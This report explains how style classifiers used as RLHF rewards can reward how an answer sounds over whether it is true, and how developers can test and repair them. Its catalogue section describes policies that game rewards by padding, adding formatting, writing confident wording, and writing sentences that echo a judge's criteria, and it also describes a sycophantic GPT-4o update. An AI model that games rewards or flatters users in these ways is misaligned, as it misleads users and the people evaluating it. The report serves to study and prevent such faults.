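# Style classifiers as reward signals in RLHF: how rewarding the sound of an answer can cost truth, and how to set and check the weight

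## What a style classifier does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give answers that people prefer. It gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually represents an answer's overall quality. Some developers add a second score for style, such as how formal, short or warm the answer is, or how well it fits a chosen personality, like the "Nerdy" one in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

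A style classifier is whatever produces that second score. It scores how an answer is written without checking whether the answer is true. A model can therefore earn more reward by changing how it sounds, even if its answers stay as wrong as before, become less accurate, or sound more certain than they should.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the researchers turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained InstructGPT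 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The textbook by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual rule for turning two such numbers into a prediction about people:

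P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, people are expected to pick it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

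The model being trained is called the policy. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. In each round, the policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and credits each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO in detail.

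A policy that chases reward without restraint can end up writing repeated words or a jumble of languages, because a reward model can give high scores to text that no reader would want. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the model as it was before this round of training, the reference policy. This charge is the KL penalty, and with it the goal of training becomes:

maximize: average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

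KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the reference policy, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would rarely give. β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems in 2026 use this penalty. It limits how far the policy moves in any direction, so it penalizes a shift toward a style as much as an equally large shift toward better answers.

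Lambert writes that leading developers have expanded on InstructGPT's recipe. They now run many rounds of training, and for mathematics and code they often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. In this report, "main reward" refers to the score from either the reward model or the checking program.

### Three ways to score style

The oldest form of style classifier is a trained discriminator, a model that has learned from labeled examples to tell one kind of writing from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, trained one to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then rewarded a language model with the classifier's log odds that a text was positive. The classifier stood in for a human judge so that the researchers could count how many judgments the method needed. In *Thank you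 BART! Rewarding Pre-Trained Models Improves Formality Style Transfer* (2021), the reward was a small neural network's confidence that a rewritten sentence had the target level of formality. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes separate discriminators for sentiment, formality, irony, emotion and toxicity.

Researchers who worked on rewriting sentences knew that a style reward alone would let the meaning change. The formality project paired its classifier with a reward for preserving content, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation* (2022) used a weighted sum of style, content preservation and fluency. The original sentence determines what its rewrite should mean, but a chatbot's developers have no such reference for the answer to an open question.

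A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers against a description of the wanted style. It suits qualities that can't be reduced to a rule. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an effort to make a model express itself in a more human way, with the original model as the judge because code was useless for scoring this. Some prompted judges favor whichever answer comes first, so Cao and colleagues, who train role-playing models, have the judge compare each pair of replies in both orders, and they discard the pair if the verdict changes. In *Echo-N1* (2025), researchers used a prompted judge to reward human-sounding text, but the reward kept rising while the policy's output became increasingly strange. They then trained their own judge instead.

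The simplest style classifier is code that measures length, counts headings or checks a layout. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a typical length penalty alongside a reward model trained on human preferences. With a limit of 1,000 words and a margin of 200, for example, an answer would lose nothing at up to 800 words, half a point at 900, and a full point at 1,000 or more. Anyone can read such a rule and see exactly what it rewards, but code can't measure qualities such as warmth.

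### The combined reward

The common way to use a style score is to multiply it by a weight and add it to the main reward:

R = r + w·s

Here r is the main reward for an answer, s is the classifier's style score for that answer, and w is the style weight, which the developer chooses. R is the combined reward, and training teaches the policy to increase R minus the KL penalty. With w = 0, the style classifier has no effect. Developers can combine the rewards in other ways, such as counting style only when an answer is correct, but a weighted sum is the natural place to start.

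The weight w sets how many points of reward-model score r one point of style score s is worth. For example, a policy might give two answers to a question, a true, plainly written one with r = 2.0 and s = 0.3, and a false, polished one with r = 1.4 and s = 0.9. At w = 0.5, the true answer gets the higher total reward, 2.15 to 1.85. At w = 1, they tie at 2.3. At w = 2, the false answer scores higher, 3.2 to 2.6, and training will make answers like it more common. Only the weight changes between these cases, and the reward model scores the true answer higher in all of them.

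The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the two scores. If r comes from a reward model of the usual kind and s runs from 0 to 1, then w = 1 lets the best style offset a quality gap at which people would choose the better answer 73% of the time. If s is a classifier's log odds, which have no upper limit, the same weight could outweigh the main reward. Copying a weight from another project is therefore unwise without also using the same two scores.

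Style can also enter through r. Reward models learn from human choices, and people who judge quickly are swayed by presentation. Lambert notes that longer answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to them, which is one reason RLHF tends to make models wordy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) warns that reward models may favor assertive wording or fewer hedges (phrases that signal doubt, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure"), whether or not the answer is accurate. Designers of prompted judges now guard against these biases. For example, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs its judge not to reward length, headings, confident wording or polish by themselves.

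The subject here is the deliberate style reward, w·s, but evidence about hidden preferences in r is also relevant because the training algorithm optimizes only the total reward, so a point has the same effect whichever term it came from. If the reward model already gives a bonus for confident wording and the style classifier adds another, w understates the real incentive to sound confident.

### A style reward in practice: RLVRR

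A recent system shows all the parts at work. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, wanted to train models on open-ended questions without a reward model, and built the entire reward out of code. They call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards, or RLVRR. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) writes reference answers, which serve as examples of a good response.
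2. The same model reads a reference answer and picks three to six measurable features of its style, such as its approximate length, its number of paragraphs or its use of bullet points. For every feature it writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any new answer. Its instructions forbid it to judge facts, relevance or correctness.
3. It gives each function a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The style score of a new answer is the total weight of the checks that the answer passes.
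4. For content, the model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out keywords for each from the reference answers. Code then measures how much of the sequence of keywords reappears, in the same order, in the new answer.
5. The policy produces eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO trains it on the average of the content score and the style score. Apart from a constant factor of one half, that is the combined reward with w = 1.

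Jiang and colleagues then ran an ablation, in which they removed parts of the reward one at a time and retrained the model to see what each part contributed. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. The average covers five chat and instruction-following benchmarks, three of which have their own columns in the table.

| Reward used in training | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
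|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 22.0 |
| Full RLVRR | 31.1 | 23.7 | 35.3 | 37.7 |
| No style score | 28.3 | 19.6 | 28.5 | 36.6 |
| Style checks without weights | 29.9 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 36.2 |
| No content score | 18.1 | 9.6 | 10.2 | 28.6 |
| Keywords counted, order ignored | 17.8 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 29.0 |

The style score contributed 2.8 points and the content score 13. Style checks alone still raised the model's score from 9.6 to 18.1, even though that reward didn't measure the content of the answers.

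The 2.8 points came mainly from benchmarks scored by a language-model judge. Removing the style score lowered results by 4.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares each answer with a rival's and picks the better one. It lowered results by 1.1 points on IFEval, where code checks whether the answer obeyed the instructions. The style reward may have made the answers better, or the judge may simply score tidy answers higher. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations.

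These benchmarks also don't test whether answers are true. Under the full reward, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose slightly, from 66.8 to 67.9. But Jiang and colleagues report results for the version without style only on the chat benchmarks, so we can't tell how the style score itself affected the model's accuracy.

### The case for rewarding style

Still, the ablation supports the claim that form is part of quality, which critics of RLHF long resisted. "Style is intertwined with what the information is," Lambert writes, and illustrates this with two explanations of RLHF from versions of the same model, Tülu 3. The version without preference training wrote four paragraphs of prose, while the version with it gave similar information as a definition, a numbered list and headed sections on applications and challenges. Someone looking for a particular fact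 will find it sooner in the second answer.

Form can also carry information. Numbered steps show that a repair has to be done in a fixed order, and a reader who sees "I think" before a date knows to check it before relying on it. Rewarding numbered steps therefore teaches the model to communicate order, while penalizing "I think" may teach it to leave out its uncertainty.

The gains have limits. In 2023, Qwen's developers found that preference training raised human ratings but lowered benchmark scores, and Lambert says other early projects met the same trade-off. Later, Olmo 3's developers passed over the versions that did best on chat benchmarks and released one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which proposes training on weighted lists of criteria, says that factual correctness must outweigh clarity of style. A style reward is worth having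 if it meets that condition, and the developer has to measure whether a given w does.

### When the measure becomes the target

This problem is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version, which Lambert traces to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If careful writers tend to write formally, formal answers will be more accurate than average, and a formality score will look like a decent guide to accuracy. But a policy trained on that score learns to write formally, which is far easier than learning to be careful, and the score then indicates only how formal an answer is.

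In such a case, the policy is reward hacking, which means it raises the measured reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. The policy doesn't need to intend this, because training strengthens whatever scores well. In the last row of the RLVRR table, for example, Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in an answer. The model wrote extremely long answers that contained more keywords, and its average fell by 13 points.

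Rewards for truth can also be hacked. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on how many claims in an answer the evidence supports. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and about two fifths of long answers contained such filler.

Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that a policy that hacks a reward has become better at earning it, even on new prompts. Testing on more prompts will not expose the fault if the same reward scores the answers. The lecture's main example is OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward outweighed the main ones, and the model began to flatter people and endorse almost anything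 they told it. The update had done well in OpenAI's offline tests, and users in a trial had preferred it, but the company withdrew it after three days.

### Accuracy and calibration

To find out whether a style reward makes answers less accurate, a developer needs measures that are separate from the reward. One of the two most important is factual accuracy, which is the share of answers that are true or, for long answers, the share of individual claims that are true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measures accuracy by claim, dividing the number of claims that the evidence supports by the total number of claims, with a small adjustment to avoid dividing by zero.

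Accuracy can fail while the style is excellent. Jiang and colleagues asked several of their models whether Facebook had changed its name. A model trained only to imitate example answers replied in one correct sentence. One trained against an ordinary reward model replied with a smooth, detailed paragraph which said that the name was still Facebook and that the rebranding announced in October 2021 had come to nothing. (It is a single example, which they chose to show off their own method.)

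Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. Claims stated with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time, and claims stated without hedging should almost always be true.

A model can lose calibration without losing accuracy. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. It answers 50 without hedging and gets 48 of those right, and it hedges on the other 50 and gets 22 right. A developer then trains it to write crisp, direct prose, and it gives the same 100 answers without the hedges. Its accuracy is still 70%, so a test that counts only right answers won't detect the harm. But the share of its unhedged answers that are right has fallen from 96% to 70%, and readers can no longer use hedges to tell which answers to doubt.

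A model can also get worse and stay well calibrated if its stated confidence falls with its accuracy. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence is well calibrated but useless for many purposes. For the same reason, a reward for confidence needs to be paired with a reward for correctness. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) includes a correctness reward because the model could otherwise maximize the confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

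## Finding out what the classifier rewards before training

A developer can find many of a style classifier's faults before training by having it score texts chosen to expose them. This takes far less compute than a training run, and many classifiers and reward models fail such tests. A classifier that passes may still fail later, and there is a proof that no test on a fixed set of texts can certify a reward.

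### Why accuracy on ordinary text isn't enough

Suppose a developer trains a formality classifier on emails and chat messages, and it labels 95% of new messages correctly. It may rely only on the formal messages having fewer contractions, fewer exclamation marks and longer words. The people who wrote the messages weren't trying to earn a score, so these cues almost always appeared in messages that really were formal. The developer can't tell from the 95% accuracy how the classifier would label informal messages with these cues, or formal messages without them, because the test messages included almost none of either.

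Training tends to produce those cases because it makes higher-scoring answers more likely, whatever raised their scores. If one of eight answers to a prompt has a few more long words and scores slightly higher, training makes long words more common, and the next round starts from there. After enough rounds, the policy writes text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and the classifier's scores become little better than guesses.

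Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call such cues "survivor features" because they still affect the score after training has compressed many human preferences into a single number. A policy can make its text longer or tidier more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training makes longer or tidier text more likely. They present this as a hypothesis that would explain why different training methods lead to similar tricks.

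A cue that a style classifier relies on can do harm even if it belongs to the style. For example, a crispness score that falls with every "I think" measures crispness correctly, but it also penalizes useful hedges. A developer who only checks whether the score matches the style will miss this problem, though the same check would catch a warmth score that wrongly rises with length.

### Six ways to raise a surface score

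Padding is the most common way that policies exploit a reward model. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two models had to pick a category for a news headline. One answered "Arts & Culture". The other gave the same category and then copied out the headline, and GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the longer answer. When a reward model has learned from people to favor length, policies add repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases, according to Wang and colleagues, and reasoning models may add loops of pointless self-correction. Padding shows up as a word count that rises during training while the number of distinct claims stays the same.

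Lists and bold type work in a similar way, because well-organized answers often have them and a classifier can detect them easily. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rank two solutions to a problem about a 60-meter building's shadow. Both gave 148.51 meters, and GPT-4 favored the one with more rigorous notation. When the researchers bolded the other solution's headings and key terms, GPT-4 favored that one instead. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time. A developer should look for headings and bullet points in answers that need only one sentence.

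Certainty words matter most for calibration. "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" is no better than "I think it's Sydney", but a classifier that can't check the fact can score only the tone. It may prefer the first answer because confident answers were probably right more often in its training data. If hedges disappear from answers to hard questions as fast as from answers to easy ones, the policy may be learning this preference. A reward can also favor the appearance of careful doubt. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search for undeserved preferences in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, using 50 pairs of scored answers. The possible weaknesses it found included redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and "quantified uncertainty", which a policy could exploit by attaching invented percentages to its claims.

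Stock openings are easy to add because they take only a few words. Asked for five countries that start with S, one model began "Sure, here are five countries" and another began "Here are 5 countries". The answers were otherwise almost the same, and GPT-4 chose the one with "Sure", probably because such openings usually come before an answer that does what the user asked, while refusals open differently. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a tool that searches labeled text for shortcuts, reports an extreme case from the safety part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Apologetic refusal phrases there predicted an answer's label every time they appeared. Counting how often each five-word opening appears in a policy's answers can show whether a few openings are taking over.

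Repeating a phrase raises the reward when a classifier adds up evidence across a text, so an answer with two instances of "I completely understand" scores higher than an answer with one. The classifier may also happen to overrate a particular phrase. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that the developers of Constitutional AI, which grades answers against written principles, found that too much training led to boilerplate and overly harsh replies. The sign of a phrase being over-rewarded is that it appears in answers to unrelated prompts, and more often than in the reference policy's answers.

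The last trick, which works on prompted judges, is to repeat the words of the grading criteria. In Shan and Shao's example, a policy may learn to write "I have ensured safety" if the judge's instructions list safety as a criterion. The judge scores the answer on evidence that it meets the criterion, and the easiest evidence to produce is a sentence saying that it does. A simple check is to delete every sentence in which the answer describes itself and score the answer again. If the score drops a lot, the judge was rewarding those claims. Shan and Shao describe their account of this trick as a synthesis of the literature, but they regard over-optimization in general as an established finding.

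### How few examples it takes to bias a reward model

The models in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) are now old, but the paper's design is still worth copying. Zhang and colleagues collected answers that contained a pattern such as bold type, then removed only the pattern, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern. If the pattern doesn't affect a judge's choices, each version should win about half the time. The table shows how often the version with the pattern won, counting a tie as half a win.

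| Judge or reward model | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | Emojis (%) | "Sure"-type opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 85.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

With 200 pairs, chance alone can move a win rate about 7 points either way, so ArmoRM shows no clear bias toward lists or emojis. Chance can't easily explain the other results in the table, and they share no pattern except a bias toward bold text. Emojis helped an answer greatly with Skywork-Critic and hurt it greatly with FsfairX. A developer therefore has to measure a classifier's biases and can't rely on a general list. Retraining a classifier to remove some biases can also leave another one stronger, as the last row shows. Other researchers had made OffsetBias by retraining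 FsfairX to remove several known biases, which didn't include formatting, and its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%.

The second experiment measured how much biased data it takes to produce such a preference. The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a set of answers that GPT-4 had scored, and took 71,600 pairs with a clear winner. They deleted every example containing bold type or lists and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added a few pairs in which the version with bold type or a list always won, and trained again.

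With the clean data, the win rate for lists was 51%. Adding 0.14% biased pairs raised it to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 61% with 0.14% biased pairs and to 88% with 0.7%. The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500. Someone reading a sample of the data would not notice them, and a style classifier trained on a few thousand labels could pick up a bias from a few dozen biased ones.

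Finally, Zhang and colleagues biased a reward model toward both patterns and trained policies on it using offline direct preference optimization (DPO), iterative DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains the policy on pairs of better and worse answers. The offline version collects all the pairs at the start, and the iterative version collects new ones from the updated policy after each round. PPO is an older relative of GRPO and scores fresh answers throughout training. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 is the judge-scored chat benchmark with a correction for length, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming.

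| Policy | Answers with bold (%) | Answers with lists (%) | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |

Bold type went from one answer in 270 to about one in four. The methods that kept collecting fresh answers exploited the bias more than offline DPO did. The first round of iterative DPO used a third of the prompts and produced about as much of the bias as the whole offline run. Under iterative DPO, the score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, roughly tripled, while programming hardly changed and mathematics rose by 3.6 points, so the chat score alone would have overstated the improvement. Under PPO, mathematics fell by 3.3 points.

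Ordinary preference data evidently contain enough of the bias to increase formatting on their own. Two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, with no planted bias, also used far more formatting. One used bold type in 41.5% of its answers, more than any model in the table.

Deleting the data that teaches the bias works poorly. Removing every pair with bold type or lists meant discarding 57% of the dataset, and the reward model's accuracy on hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. The researchers got better results by training a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and penalizing any correlation between the quality output and the amount of formatting. This cut the win rate of bold type from 89% to 54.5% with no loss of accuracy on the hard comparisons.

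Reward models have become much better since then, at least on tests of formatting. RM-Bench has a "Hard" setting in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that an older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 49.3% of these cases, and its successor of the same size in 86.5%. A version trained on 40 million pairs reached 93.5%.

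But results vary with the test. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used real users' votes to build a set of pairs in which style favors one answer and the users chose the other. Five reward models agreed with the users in only 20% to 51% of the pairs, and a small model from the newer Skywork series agreed in 23%. These pairs are harder than average because the researchers picked them for this conflict. Even if a reward model scores well on somebody else's benchmark, it still needs testing on the features that one's own reward might affect.

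### Test 1: swap one feature and keep the content

A swap test compares two answers that differ in one feature. The 200 pairs for each format pattern were swap tests, and the same method works for hedging, which matters more for accuracy and calibration. For each question with a known answer, the developer writes four versions: correct and direct (C), correct and hedged (C+U), incorrect and hedged (I+U), and incorrect and direct (I). The U stands for uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, give the order in which a sound reward should rank them, provided the reward model is able to judge the question at all:

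r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

C should rank first because it is right and has no needless warning. Any right answer should rank above any wrong one. The direct wrong answer should rank last, because a warning would at least give the reader a reason to check it.

A style classifier can't satisfy this order by itself, since it gives C and I about the same score. The order should hold for the combined reward R = r + w·s at the weight that the developer plans to use. Let δ be the number of points by which the style score favors direct wording over hedged wording. Then R ranks the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong one only if

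r(I+U) − r(I) ≥ w·δ

In this invented example, the main reward ranks all four answers correctly, and the style classifier scores direct answers higher by δ = 0.5.

| Answer | r | s | R at w = 0.5 | R at w = 1 | R at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.45 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| Correct, hedged | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Incorrect, hedged | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
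| Incorrect, direct | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.9 |

At w = 0.5 the answers keep their order. Above w = 0.6 a wrong answer gets a higher reward when stated flatly than when hedged, and above w = 3 the flat wrong answer scores higher than even the hedged right one. The best answer scores highest at all these weights, so a test that only compares right answers with wrong ones, both stated flatly, would not detect these changes in order.

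Real reward models usually start from a worse position. Fein and colleagues tested five: three from the newer Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The questions came from four sets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. The researchers hedged answers by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

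Overall, all five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. The only exception in the data was the AllenAI model on general knowledge, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time. The strongest model, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and on mathematics it scored the hedged wrong answer higher in 0.7% of cases. Hedging the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at picking it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

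On academic questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had judged wrongly, it still scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time. Its penalty for hedging was therefore almost unrelated to whether it could identify the correct answer. The same model had improved greatly on RM-Bench, so training away a preference for elaborate formatting can leave a preference for certainty in place.

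The same researchers ran a swap test on length. They took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, about 171 words long on average, and had a language model stretch them to about 477 words without changing the result. Then they checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Accuracy points lost when the correct answer hedges | Accuracy with a concise correct solution (%) | Accuracy with a long correct solution (%) |
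|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 9.4 | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The old DeBERTa model has the usual bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish right from wrong solutions of equal length, and it appears accurate only when the right one is longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length but overcorrected, so a wrong solution now often scores higher than a longer correct one. A reward model can reasonably score a correct solution lower for padding, but not below a wrong one. Adding a brevity score to one of the newer models would penalize length twice.

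To run such tests on a style classifier, a developer can take a few hundred questions with known answers, write the four versions of each, and count how often the classifier, the main reward and the combined reward break each part of the order. It's worth using several hedges, because one like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" also makes the answer longer, and a bias about length could be mistaken for one about doubt. It's also worth running a swap test on each item in the catalogue above and on the wanted style itself. If a formal rewrite of a casual answer doesn't raise the formality score, the classifier isn't measuring formality.

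Swap tests find only the faults someone thought to test for. Automatic searches like the one in *RewardExplainer* can suggest other candidate faults, because they start from the scores and work back to a description of what may have raised them.

### Test 2: see how far a few surface features get

The second test, which needs no new answers, is to train a very simple model using only a few surface features and measure how well it predicts the labels used to test the real classifier. If the simple model does nearly as well as the real classifier, the real classifier's accuracy is no evidence that it has learned anything beyond those features.

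In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used this method to check their own benchmark. Each pair of answers in it has one that follows a particular user's wishes and one that avoids them, and they wanted to be sure that reward models couldn't tell the two apart by style. They trained two small classifiers. The first used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little content. The second used five numbers: the answer's length, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, density of punctuation and number of sentences. They tested both classifiers on users who weren't in the training data.

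The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues reasonably conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers, but 65% is well above the 50% expected by chance. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 72% to 76%. Several others scored in the sixties, and one of the Skywork models got 61% on questions about art and entertainment, where a classifier using only function words got 65%. The small classifiers had an advantage, because they were trained on this benchmark's own answers and the Skywork model wasn't. Still, 65% accuracy on this benchmark is weak evidence that a model understands what anyone wants.

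The researchers ran two more checks to address this worry. They had a language model reword every answer while keeping its meaning, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by no more than 2.1 points, so those models weren't relying on exact phrasing. They also found that the better answers shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as many words with the user's criteria as the worse ones did, which they take as a sign that the difference lies in content. But a judge that merely counted words from the criteria would also favor the better answers, so this result can't rule out the last trick in the catalogue.

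Because a style classifier is meant to detect style, the test should instead measure how few features can reproduce its scores. If length and the number of exclamation marks predict most of a warmth score, training will change those two things. The developer can also run the test on the data behind the main reward. When *UNMASK*'s tool searched the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest predictors of the label were structural features, such as length and formatting, rather than words. The tool also tried 95 candidate features on the part that tests following precise instructions, and none held up as a predictor. The second result is only mildly reassuring, because the tool can't find a shortcut that its features don't express.

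### Test 3: read the answers that score highest

In the third test, known as best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes many answers to each prompt, say 64, and the developer reads the one with the highest score. This imitates training on a small scale, because it selects for whatever the score rewards, and it often turns up tricks that nobody had thought to test for. The developer should run the test with the style score alone, with the main reward alone, and with the combined reward at the planned weight. A pattern that appears only with the combined reward comes from the way the two scores interact.

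As well as reading the answers, a developer can count how often each feature in the catalogue appears in the top answers and compare that with its frequency in all the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that, with both biases planted in the reward model, the share of selected answers with bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

These comparisons need to be among answers to the same prompt. Stories tend to be longer than sums, so if stories also score higher, length and reward will look related across the whole dataset even if the reward ignores length within each prompt. A low correlation across the dataset can also hide a relationship within prompts. Fein and colleagues examined an earlier length-bias correction that cut the average correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among the 64 answers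 to a single prompt, however, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.116. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't use the correlation across prompts that the correction reduced.

Best-of-n can also rank reward models differently from tests on fixed pairs. Of the six reward models that Ma and colleagues used to select answers, the smallest InternLM2 model was the least accurate on their pairs, at 49% to 59%. Yet the answers it selected were the second best of the six, and the policy they trained on it with PPO also ranked second. Judging prepared pairs correctly is evidently a different skill from picking the best of many answers by one model.

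The test misses tricks that the reference policy rarely uses. Before training, the policy in *From Lists to Emojis* used bold type in about 0.37% of its answers. If that rate were the same for every prompt, only about a fifth of the sets of 64 answers would include one with bold type, but PPO raised the rate to 22.7%. A developer can test for rare tricks by instructing the reference policy to overdo each one in turn, such as using bold type everywhere or sounding certain of everything, and checking whether the scores go up.

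### Removing a bias from the reward model

If the tests reveal a bias in a trained reward model, the developer may be able to remove it without retraining. Fein and colleagues propose a repair that uses the way most reward models compute their scores. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. A final layer then multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so that r = v·h + b, where v is the list of coefficients and b is a constant. The repair takes four steps:

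1. Write answers with and without the unwanted feature, keeping the question and the content the same. For hedging, these are the two wordings from the swap test.
2. Run the reward model on all of them and record each hidden state.
3. Average the hidden states of each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for the feature.
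4. For every new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p before the final layer. The quantity p·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. At α = 1 it is all gone.

Putting the new hidden state into the formula for r shows what this does to the score:

repaired reward = r − α(p·h)(v·p)

The factor v·p is the weight the final layer gives the feature, and p·h is how much of the feature the answer has. The repair subtracts their product and leaves the rest of the score unchanged. Suppose a direct answer has the hidden state (2, 3), its hedged version has (2, −1), and v is (1, 0.5) with b = 0. The scores are 3.5 and 1.5. If the second coordinate represents directness, p is (0, 1), and at α = 1 both answers score 2.

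The repair worked well on hedging. Before it, the four newer models lost an average of 9 to 31 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. Afterward they lost less than 2, and the old DeBERTa model slightly favored hedged answers. When a model could judge a question correctly, it still scored the direct answer above the hedged one more often than not, but in some cases only 56% of the time. A policy trained on the repaired reward might therefore hedge more than necessary.

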